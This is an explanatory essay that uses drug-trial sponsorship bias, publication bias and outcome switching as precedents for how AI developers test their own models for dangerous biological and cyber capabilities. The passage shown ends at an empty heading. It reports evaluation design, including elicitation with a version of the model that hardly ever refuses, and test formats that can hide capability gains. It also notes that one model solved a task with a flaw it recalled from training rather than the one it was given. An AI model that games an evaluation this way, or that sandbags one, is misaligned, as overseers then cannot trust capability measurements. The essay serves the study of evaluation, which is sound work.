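# Sponsor-funded drug trials, publication bias and trial registration as precedents for AI evaluation

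## How drug trials are run and how AI developers test for dangerous capabilities

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a treatment on people. Before a company can sell a new drug, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must accept that trials show the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. The drug's maker, rather than the regulator, usually runs those trials. It is then the trial's sponsor, the organization that initiates, pays for and is responsible for the trial.

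A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or seriously help someone else cause it, for instance through a biological attack or the hacking of critical computer systems. Companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run most of these tests on their own products and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

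People compare drug trials with tests for dangerous AI capabilities because in both, the party with most to gain from a favourable result designs the test, runs it and chooses what to report. This arrangement is much older in medicine, where researchers have spent decades measuring the bias that comes with it. How far their findings apply to AI is disputed.

### A drug trial, step by step

Suppose a company has a pill that it hopes will prevent heart attacks. Smaller trials have shown what dose people tolerate and have given some hint that the pill works. The company now plans the large trial on which approval will depend. (The company and its numbers are imaginary.)

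A trial follows a written plan called the protocol, which sets who may join, what dose they take, what the comparison group takes instead, how long the trial lasts and what will count as success. The sponsor writes it, often with help from academic doctors whom it pays. An ethics committee must approve the protocol, and the regulator can object to it or tell the sponsor beforehand what evidence it would accept. But the sponsor makes the initial choices, and they can greatly affect how good the drug looks. For example, a pill that looks impressive against a placebo may show little advantage over a proper dose of the best existing drug.

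The next step is randomisation, in which a computer randomly assigns each patient to the pill or to the comparison group, which here receives a placebo. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from luck. The doctors who enrol patients must not be able to predict the next assignment, or they could steer sicker patients into one group. The trial is also blinded to prevent bias after assignment. The placebo looks like the pill, and in a double-blind trial neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking which, so their hopes for the drug cannot influence the care given or the symptoms recorded. The sponsor sets all this up or hires a contract research organisation to do it, and the doctors at the trial's hospitals also work under contract.

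A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures to judge the treatment. Most trials have several, and the conclusion rests on the primary one. Our sponsor could choose deaths, heart attacks or the level of cholesterol in the blood. Cholesterol changes sooner and costs less to measure, but lowering it matters to patients only if it leads to fewer heart attacks. The sponsor proposes the primary endpoint, and the regulator may refuse to base an approval on a weak one. In our example, they settle on heart attacks within three years.

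Before anyone learns which patients received which treatment, the sponsor's statisticians write down how they will analyse the data, including how they will handle patients who stopped taking the pill. They usually count these patients in their randomly assigned group. Then they unblind the data and compare the groups.

### Reading the result

Of 1,000 patients on placebo, 100 had a heart attack, a risk of 10%. Of 1,000 on the pill, 70 did, a risk of 7%. The *risk ratio* is the risk on the pill divided by the risk on placebo, 0.70. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 means the risk was lower on the pill.

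Luck alone could produce some gap between two groups, so statisticians put a range around the ratio. The usual range is the 95% *confidence interval*, and the method behind it would capture the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 trials like this one. For a risk ratio they work on the logarithmic scale:

$$\ln(0.70) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{70}-\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{100}-\tfrac{1}{1000}}$$

Converted back to ratios, the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.94, so the data are consistent with a pill that prevents anywhere from 6% to 48% of heart attacks.

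The *p-value* is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the pill did nothing. Here it is about 0.02, or one in fifty. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the drug is useless.

If the trial had only 200 patients in each group and the risks were the same, there would be 20 heart attacks on placebo and 14 on the pill. The risk ratio would still be 0.70, but the interval would run from 0.36 to 1.35, and the p-value would be about 0.28. This is a *null result*, meaning that the researchers cannot rule out "no difference". It does not show that the pill fails, either, because the interval still includes a large benefit.

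The small trial lacked *statistical power*, the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true risks are 10% and 7%, a trial with 200 patients per group will reach significance only about one time in five, and a trial with 1,000 per group about two times in three. To reach the customary 80%, the sponsor, which chooses the trial's size and pays for every patient, would have to enrol roughly 1,360 per group.

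### To the regulator and the journal

After the trial, the sponsor writes a clinical study report, often thousands of pages long, and submits it to the regulator with its application to sell the drug. FDA reviewers also receive each patient's records and can redo the analysis themselves. The regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug and what the label may claim.

Most doctors who read about a trial will read the journal article, which is a few pages long. Many countries now require sponsors to post summary results, but the sponsor still has great influence over whether and when an article appears and what it emphasizes. The sponsor's employees or hired writers often draft the text, and the journal's reviewers normally don't see the underlying data. Even in an honest article, the sponsor can choose how to present a result. Our sponsor can truthfully write that its pill cut heart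 attacks by 30%, or that it prevented heart attacks in three of every hundred patients.

### A dangerous capability evaluation, step by step

AI developers write most of the rules for their own evaluations, in documents known as frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of them. Set beside the drug trial, its procedure looks like this:

| Step | Drug trial | Evaluation at OpenAI |
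|---|---|---|
| The question | Protocol, by the sponsor; ethics committee and regulator can object | Threat model, by OpenAI with experts it consults |
| The measure | Primary endpoint, which the sponsor proposes and the regulator may refuse | Tests that OpenAI builds or adopts |
| The conditions | Dose, comparison, blinding; sponsor | Elicitation; OpenAI, or an outside tester it works with |
| The line | Analysis plan, by the sponsor's statisticians | Score thresholds, by OpenAI |
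| The internal record | Clinical study report, to the regulator | Capabilities report, to an internal advisory group |
| The public record | Journal article and posted results | Model report |
| The verdict | Regulator | OpenAI's leadership |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI declared that it had crossed the highest of the company's own thresholds for hacking ability.

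A developer first builds a threat model, an account of how its AI could lead to disaster. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. In each area it defines two levels. A model at the *High* level significantly increases existing dangers, while one at the *Critical* level could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

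Evaluators can't test for dangerous capabilities by letting a model loose on a power grid, so they use substitute tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several. Automated question sets and computer tasks are quick to run, but the Institute would not draw strong conclusions from them alone. Experts can also probe a model by hand for days. The slowest method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a harmful kind of task with and without the model. Of the field's methods, this is the closest to the heart trial above, because it also measures the difference between two groups.

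OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the automated tests and expert work used to evaluate Astra. One automated test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards an attack with each. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI distrusted the figure because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a new version, which has 20 recently disclosed flaws according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws.

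**Elicitation.** A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's rules call for the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In the expert-led tests, Astra could use the web and run up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. The supervising experts could watch for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences. They had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

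OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If a model scores below them, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. A score used this way is a rule-out threshold.

OpenAI assumes that a novice who wants to make a known pathogen will get stuck on practical laboratory skill, so its biology tests measure that skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, calls this design a bottleneck assessment. One of the tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how and a threshold of 80%, the score that the most common expert answers would get. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the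 higher figure, which is the more cautious choice. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests at this level, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology.

OpenAI used four tests for the Critical level in biology, three of them new, and Astra did not cross the threshold on any of them. One test asks a model to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. The best version of Astra scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI says the thresholds for the new tests were hard to set and expects to change them. It set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic reached a similarly mixed conclusion about its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to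 make a novel one.

OpenAI considered the automated scores and the expert-led attacks together, as its rules allow, and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Not all the evidence supported that rating. Irregular, an outside security laboratory that also tested the model, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

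**Model report.** The developer then publishes a report on its tests, also called a system card. OpenAI promises to include the scope of testing, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise where safety or trade secrets require it. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release, as a web page with a change log. Within three weeks, it had revised the section on alignment and corrected some health-related scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured test.

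**Release decision.** The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI should halt further development after a Critical finding until it has specified safeguards fit for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September, it declared in a single statement that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model, at first limiting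 access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

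## Do trials paid for by the maker favour the product?

Studies paid for by a product's maker favour the product more often than other studies do, a tendency researchers call *sponsorship bias*. It is a pattern across many studies, so readers cannot detect it from a single trial. Our imaginary pill cut heart attacks by 30% in its maker's trial, but a reader cannot tell from that number whether someone else's trial would have found 30% or 15%.

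Sponsorship bias can arise even when the data are genuine and the methods are sound, because a sponsor can choose a question to which it expects a flattering answer. It differs from fraud, which means inventing or altering data, and from poor method, such as letting doctors guess which treatment the next patient will get or losing track of a third of the patients.

### What happens when someone else pays

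The standard work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues gathered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. They pooled the comparisons as risk ratios, each being the share of industry studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

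| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

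If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry studies found the same. The reviewers graded this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. Another 19 papers examined the size of the reported benefit, but their methods differed too much for the results to be pooled, so the review shows how often industry studies favour the product but not by how much.

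The result for harms is inconclusive. The confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results in maker-funded trials than in other trials to almost three times as many, and the evidence is of very low quality, though Lundh and colleagues describe the two groups as similar. Underreporting of side effects could also distort the comparison.

The reviewers also checked whether industry studies were worse run. They found no difference in how researchers generated the random order of treatments, hid it from the doctors enrolling patients, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry studies have a bias that standard "risk of bias" tools cannot explain.

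Those tools are checklists for judging whether researchers carried out a comparison fairly. They do not cover whether the rival drug was a sensible choice or whether patients got enough of it, and readers cannot apply them to unpublished trials. Trusting only the trials with high marks will therefore not remove sponsorship bias, and might even add to it, since industry studies get better marks for blinding.

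But company-funded trials would also get good marks for their methods if there were no bias and companies simply had better products to test. The finding makes sloppy trials an unlikely cause of the favourable results, without showing which of the other possible causes explains them.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Antipsychotics, the drugs used to treat schizophrenia, are the best-known example. By the early 2000s several companies were selling newer antipsychotics and testing them against their competitors' drugs. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of these trials. They took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, masked the drugs' names and doses, and asked two doctors who did not know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors never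 disagreed about which drug an abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for them.

The team then read the full reports, this time knowing who the sponsors were, and looked for choices that could have helped them. Many of these choices concerned the dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems, such as tremor and stiffness, without working any better. Yet several later trials allowed up to 12 mg. The maker of risperidone used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. Several trials instead set the dose of olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 mg when 20 mg was the most effective dose.

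Olanzapine can also get a head start in a trial of a few weeks, because doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps but not that of olanzapine.

A sponsor also chooses the comparator, the treatment its drug is tested against. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) studied trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that the same drug tended to be tested against weaker treatments when its maker funded the trial.

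A biased choice of patients is harder to spot. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when some of the newer drugs were tested against it. Those trials could have included patients who had already tried risperidone without success, which would have put it at a disadvantage. Heres and colleagues found that researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

A company can also favour its product through its choice of endpoint. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, the company can make weight gain the main outcome and compare the drug with one known to cause a lot. The result will be accurate but will add little to what was already known. Heres and colleagues cite a principle that patients should enter a randomised trial only if there is substantial uncertainty about which treatment would serve them best, and such a trial probably does not meet it.

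A sponsor can also set an easy target. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In some of the antipsychotic trials, a new drug counted as equivalent if it had just over 60% of the older drug's effect. If the older drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the new one could pass with data that did not rule out a reduction of only a little over 12.

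None of this requires misconduct, and Heres and colleagues did not allege any. They called most of the biases subtle and said they had no proof that these had changed any result. Proving it would require repeating a trial without the suspect choice. They also thought that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which were far too small (the smallest group in the independent trials they reviewed had nine patients). As a simple remedy for the dosing problem, they suggested asking the rival company what dose it would recommend for its own drug.

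### Do companies simply back winners?

Companies may get better results because they pay only for trials they expect to succeed. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to a figure Oostrom cites, so a company has good reason to drop a drug that did badly in small trials. The drugs that reach its large trials would then be better than average, and so would their results.

The ratios that Lundh and colleagues pooled cannot exclude this, because the industry studies and the others may have tested different products. It is harder to explain in this way their finding that conclusions matched results less often in industry studies. A better drug should produce better results, but there is no obvious reason why it should make its maker's conclusions less likely to match them. However, that finding rests on only six papers, and the top of its confidence interval is close to 1.

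More recent figures look dramatic but are even weaker evidence about the cause. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 trials published since 2019 that had the most citations by December 2022. Industry had paid for at least part of 409 of them, and 364 of those, or 89%, favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% where industry was the only funder and 80% where it shared the cost.

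Almost all the remaining trials involved no industry-sponsored product, so the data don't show how often trials funded by others favour such products. Successful trials probably attract more citations, which would inflate the 89%. The gap between 92% and 80% may partly reflect the subject of the trials, because Covid trials favoured the sponsor less often than others did and were less often funded by industry alone.

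The study gives better evidence of how much control sponsors have. Company statisticians took part in analysing 280 of the 600 trials, and did all of the analysis for 125 of those. Data were available to others from one of the 303 trials funded by industry alone.

The contradictory antipsychotic trials are better evidence against the idea that companies just fund trials of drugs that are likely to win. If olanzapine were simply better than risperidone, it should win whoever pays for the trial. A weaker version of the idea could still be true, because each company may have picked the patients and endpoints for which its drug really was better. Both results would then be true, but a doctor would still not know which drug to prescribe.

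Oostrom addressed the question most directly, by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders. One pair was the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

In placebo-controlled trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients on the drug and 31% on placebo responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half. The gap was 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The 14-point difference between these gaps is the estimated effect of sponsorship for paroxetine against placebo.

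Oostrom extended this to 509 published double-blind trials with 1,215 treatment groups, using the regression

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + X_{ij}\gamma + G_{d(i),p(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how much better treatment group $i$ in trial $j$ did than the placebo group or, if there was none, the least effective group. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the maker of that group's drug was involved in the trial and 0 if not. $X_{ij}$ adjusts for the period of publication and the symptom scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. The term $G_{d(i),p(j)}$ gives each drug its own baseline in each pairing, so $\beta$ measures only how the same drug's results against the same competitor differ when the funder changes.

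The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. That estimate is about half the average advantage of one treatment over another in these trials, which was 0.35. The maker's involvement also raised the chance that a drug would be the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors. Both practices inflate the apparent advantage of industry trials in a simple comparison with other trials. Neither can account for the 0.17 effect, because that estimate compares trials of the same drug against the same competitor. The effect could still arise if makers run their trials early, a lucky early result helps a drug win approval, and later trials by others find a more typical result. But when Oostrom dropped all the trials published before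 approval, the effect fell only to about 0.15.

The effect was 0.25 standard deviations when industry funded all the trials of a pair of drugs, and 0.16 when the comparison included trials without industry funding. We would expect this difference if funding influences results, because two rival companies have opposite interests, while a university has no stake in either drug.

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to unpublished trials, the subject of the next section. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. This could account for anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of the effect, depending on how many unseen trials one assumes, and the higher figures depend on strong assumptions about those trials.

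Differences in measured features, such as dose, trial length and how ill the patients were, accounted for only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the interval around that figure runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. Oostrom also had no data on some features that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

For antipsychotics alone, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant. Similarly, in *Comparative Efficacy and Tolerability of 15 Antipsychotic Drugs in Schizophrenia* (2013), Leucht, Cipriani and colleagues found that accounting for industry sponsorship did not substantially change their estimates of how well the drugs worked. An earlier analysis comparing newer with older drugs, *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia*, found no consistent effect of sponsorship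 or of the comparator's dose.

So the pooled results provide rather weak evidence of sponsorship bias in the field that supplies its most famous example. One possible reason is that Heres and colleagues rated abstracts. An abstract can favour a drug because of side effects or wording, even when the difference in symptoms is small.

Outside psychiatry, *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) examined 430 trials of drugs for pain after wisdom tooth removal. It found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.241).

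I would not read much reassurance into this.

The test covered four categories at once, including the 42% of trials that did not report their funding. On the published counts, 111 of 127 sponsored trials (87%) reached statistical significance, against 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78%). The risk ratio is 1.13, with an interval of about 0.99 to 1.28, which is compatible with both no effect and the ratio of 1.27 that Lundh and colleagues found. Even a clear difference would be ambiguous, because sponsored trials were typically larger (199 patients against 60) and so had more statistical power.

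### One virology test in two formats

AI developers face similar choices when they test their own models. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which a model has to troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1 at this work.

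SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to identify all the correct answers to a question. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format, which would have hidden o3's improvement.

SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. OpenAI had also said which format it used. The two versions had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the result, although it did so clearly for another test in the same report.

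The format of an AI test matters in much the same way as the endpoint of a drug trial, but the incentives can differ. A drug company usually wants its trial to detect a difference, whereas a developer that hopes to show its new model is no more dangerous than the last may benefit from a test too insensitive to detect a difference.

Developers choose comparators, too. Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, from June 2025, compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of other Gemini models. A reader could see that it had improved somewhat, but not whether its scores were high enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the comparison flattered the model, since the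 experts had taken the harder format.)

### Why nobody can yet repeat the drug comparison for AI

These individual cases cannot show whether developers' tests favour developers in general. To find out, researchers would need many results on the same question from people with different interests, as Oostrom had. In AI, this means having the developer and someone else each run the same test on the same model.

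Such pairs are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result. The other 1.8% are probably not typical, since people tend to repeat tests on models and benchmarks that have already attracted attention.

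When several organisations reported the same measure, Reuel and colleagues found that their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Developer bias can produce such gaps, but so can differences in elicitation, and most reports leave out at least some of the settings used. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the developers' reports included none of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, and the outsiders' reports included 16.6%. A researcher who finds two different scores therefore usually can't tell whether the gap is due to who ran the test or to the method they used.

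Tests for dangerous capabilities are even harder to compare, because developers keep some of the questions private. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example questions. There are good reasons not to publish such material, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without it.

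## Publication bias and outcome switching

A company can keep a disappointing trial out of the journals, but it also has other options. Suppose our imaginary heart pill fails. Of 1,000 patients on placebo, 100 have a heart attack, compared with 96 of 1,000 on the pill. Doctors could still end up thinking well of the pill in any of four ways.

### What can happen to a failed trial

Publication bias is the distortion of the published record that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. Even if every article doctors read is accurate, reading them carefully won't reveal a trial that none of them mentions.

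In outcome switching, researchers report a different endpoint from the one they planned, without disclosing the change. For example, if a drug does not prevent heart attacks but patients taking it make fewer hospital visits for chest pain, the article can focus on those visits instead. Researchers can also demote the planned endpoint to a secondary one or measure it at a different time. The review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites an analysis of 27 studies in which the median rate of mismatch between planned and published primary outcomes was 31%.

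Articles rarely mention a switch, so readers have to compare the article with the original plan to discover one. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switches in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 articles disclosed the change. Of the 16 switches whose effect the researchers could judge, six favoured a significant result. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switches in 104 of 212 trials, and 16 of the 104 came with a justification.

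**The analysis changes.** The company keeps heart attacks as its endpoint but analyses the data in several ways. It can leave out patients who stopped taking the pill, adjust for age, or look only at men or only at diabetics. It then publishes the analysis with a favourable result as if it were the only one. This is harder to catch than a switched endpoint because the endpoint in the article matches the one in the plan. A reader would need a detailed analysis plan to detect the change.

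Some articles correctly report the result for the planned outcome but describe a failure as a success, which researchers call *spin*. Typical examples in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* were calling a non-significant result "encouraging" or describing it as a "trend toward improvement".

Spin is the only one of the four that a reader can reliably detect from the paper alone, by finding the result for the primary endpoint and ignoring how the paper describes it. The abstract alone may still mislead a reader. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of trials that had missed their primary endpoint and found spin in 57% of the abstracts.

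### The chance of a lucky result

A company that chooses an endpoint after seeing the data has many chances to find a favorable result by luck, even if the replacement endpoint is as good a measure as the planned one.

Suppose the pill does nothing, and call a result significant if its p-value is below $\alpha$. Each test then has a probability $\alpha$ of giving a false positive and a probability $1-\alpha$ of not giving one. If the tests are independent, the probability that none of $k$ tests gives a false positive is $(1-\alpha)^k$. The probability of at least one is therefore

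$$P = 1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.05 and 20 independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. It is about 10% with two endpoints and 23% with five. With 14 or more, a false positive is more likely than not.

Two qualifications lower this figure. The usual test is two-sided, so half of the false positives would make the pill look harmful, which a company would not want to advertise. Counting only those that make it look good means setting $\alpha$ to 0.025, which gives 40% for 20 endpoints. The endpoints of a real trial are also rarely independent, since patients who avoid heart attacks tend to spend less time in hospital. If all 20 endpoints always moved together, they would amount to a single test.

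The FDA discusses the problem in its guidance for companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With 20 endpoints, each would need a p-value below 0.0025, and the overall chance of a false positive would fall back to just under 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests there were. An article that reports the best of 20 endpoints can look just like an article about a trial with only one.

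The same formula applies to whole trials. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal used the term "file drawer problem" for studies that go unpublished because they found no effect. In the worst case he described, the journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of trials that does not depend on their results. The FDA has such a list because companies must register every trial they intend to use in support of an application, along with its planned methods. They must later submit the results according to those methods.

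Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with journal articles. They examined 74 placebo-controlled studies, which included 12,564 patients and tested 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. For each study, they recorded whether the FDA considered it positive on its planned primary endpoint. They then searched for a matching article and, if necessary, sent the manufacturer a certified letter to ask about one. Few articles named a primary endpoint, so the team used the first drug-placebo comparison in the results.

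| FDA's verdict | Studies | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The "questionable" group included studies that missed their primary endpoint but did well on several secondary ones.

These articles covered 51 studies, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 studies (51%) successful. Studies the FDA judged successful were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a form that matched its verdict.

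In each of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned primary endpoint had failed and the authors presented a different result as the main one. Nine omitted the failed result, so readers could not notice the switch. The other two included it but gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They compared effect sizes, where an effect size is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.35) in the FDA's data and 0.41 (0.36 to 0.45) in the journal articles. The published benefit was therefore 32% too large overall, and between 11% and 69% for individual drugs.

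Missing studies and misleading articles both inflated the average effect. In the FDA's data, the published studies had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. So leaving out the unpublished studies raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining studies raised it further, to 0.41.

The unpublished studies were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153), so small size does not explain why they went unpublished. The usual check for publication bias would not have revealed the missing studies either. Statisticians often look for small trials with suspiciously large benefits, a sign that small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plotted the published data to look for this pattern and did not find it for any of the 12 drugs.

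Each of the 12 antidepressants beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials, so the benefit was real but exaggerated in the journals. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles, editors had rejected them, or both. The team also set aside articles that covered several studies at once, so some of the 23 studies it counted as unpublished had probably appeared in such articles.

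Publication bias occurs even where no company has a product to sell. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* followed up 55 trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Thirteen were never published. When the researchers obtained unpublished results and added them, the estimated effect of psychotherapy compared with control treatments fell from 0.52 to 0.39. The published figure was about a third too high, much as it was for antidepressants, although the corrected estimate is very uncertain (0.08 to 0.70).

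### What improved with newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive in journals. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with the failure openly reported. For the older drugs, the share had been about one in ten (4 of 37 by the follow-up's count, 3 of 36 by the original study's).

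The journals also exaggerated the benefit less than they had for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the gap disappeared. That test is rather generous, though, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, and companies were always willing to publish those results.

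The improvement was uneven across drugs. Every trial of the two drugs approved in 2013, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, was reported openly, whereas five trials of vilazodone were never published. With only four drugs in the sample, one company's habits can change the average a great deal. Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials and posting their results played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought about much of it anyway.

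Two of the trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show how changing the analysis can change the result. Each had failed according to the FDA. They appeared only in a joint article, which pooled them and did not use the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned results, they got an effect size of 0.10 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28, which is a null result. The article reported that neither trial had succeeded by itself, but only from the fifth page of the results onwards, and not in the abstract.

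### The best of 27 chatbots

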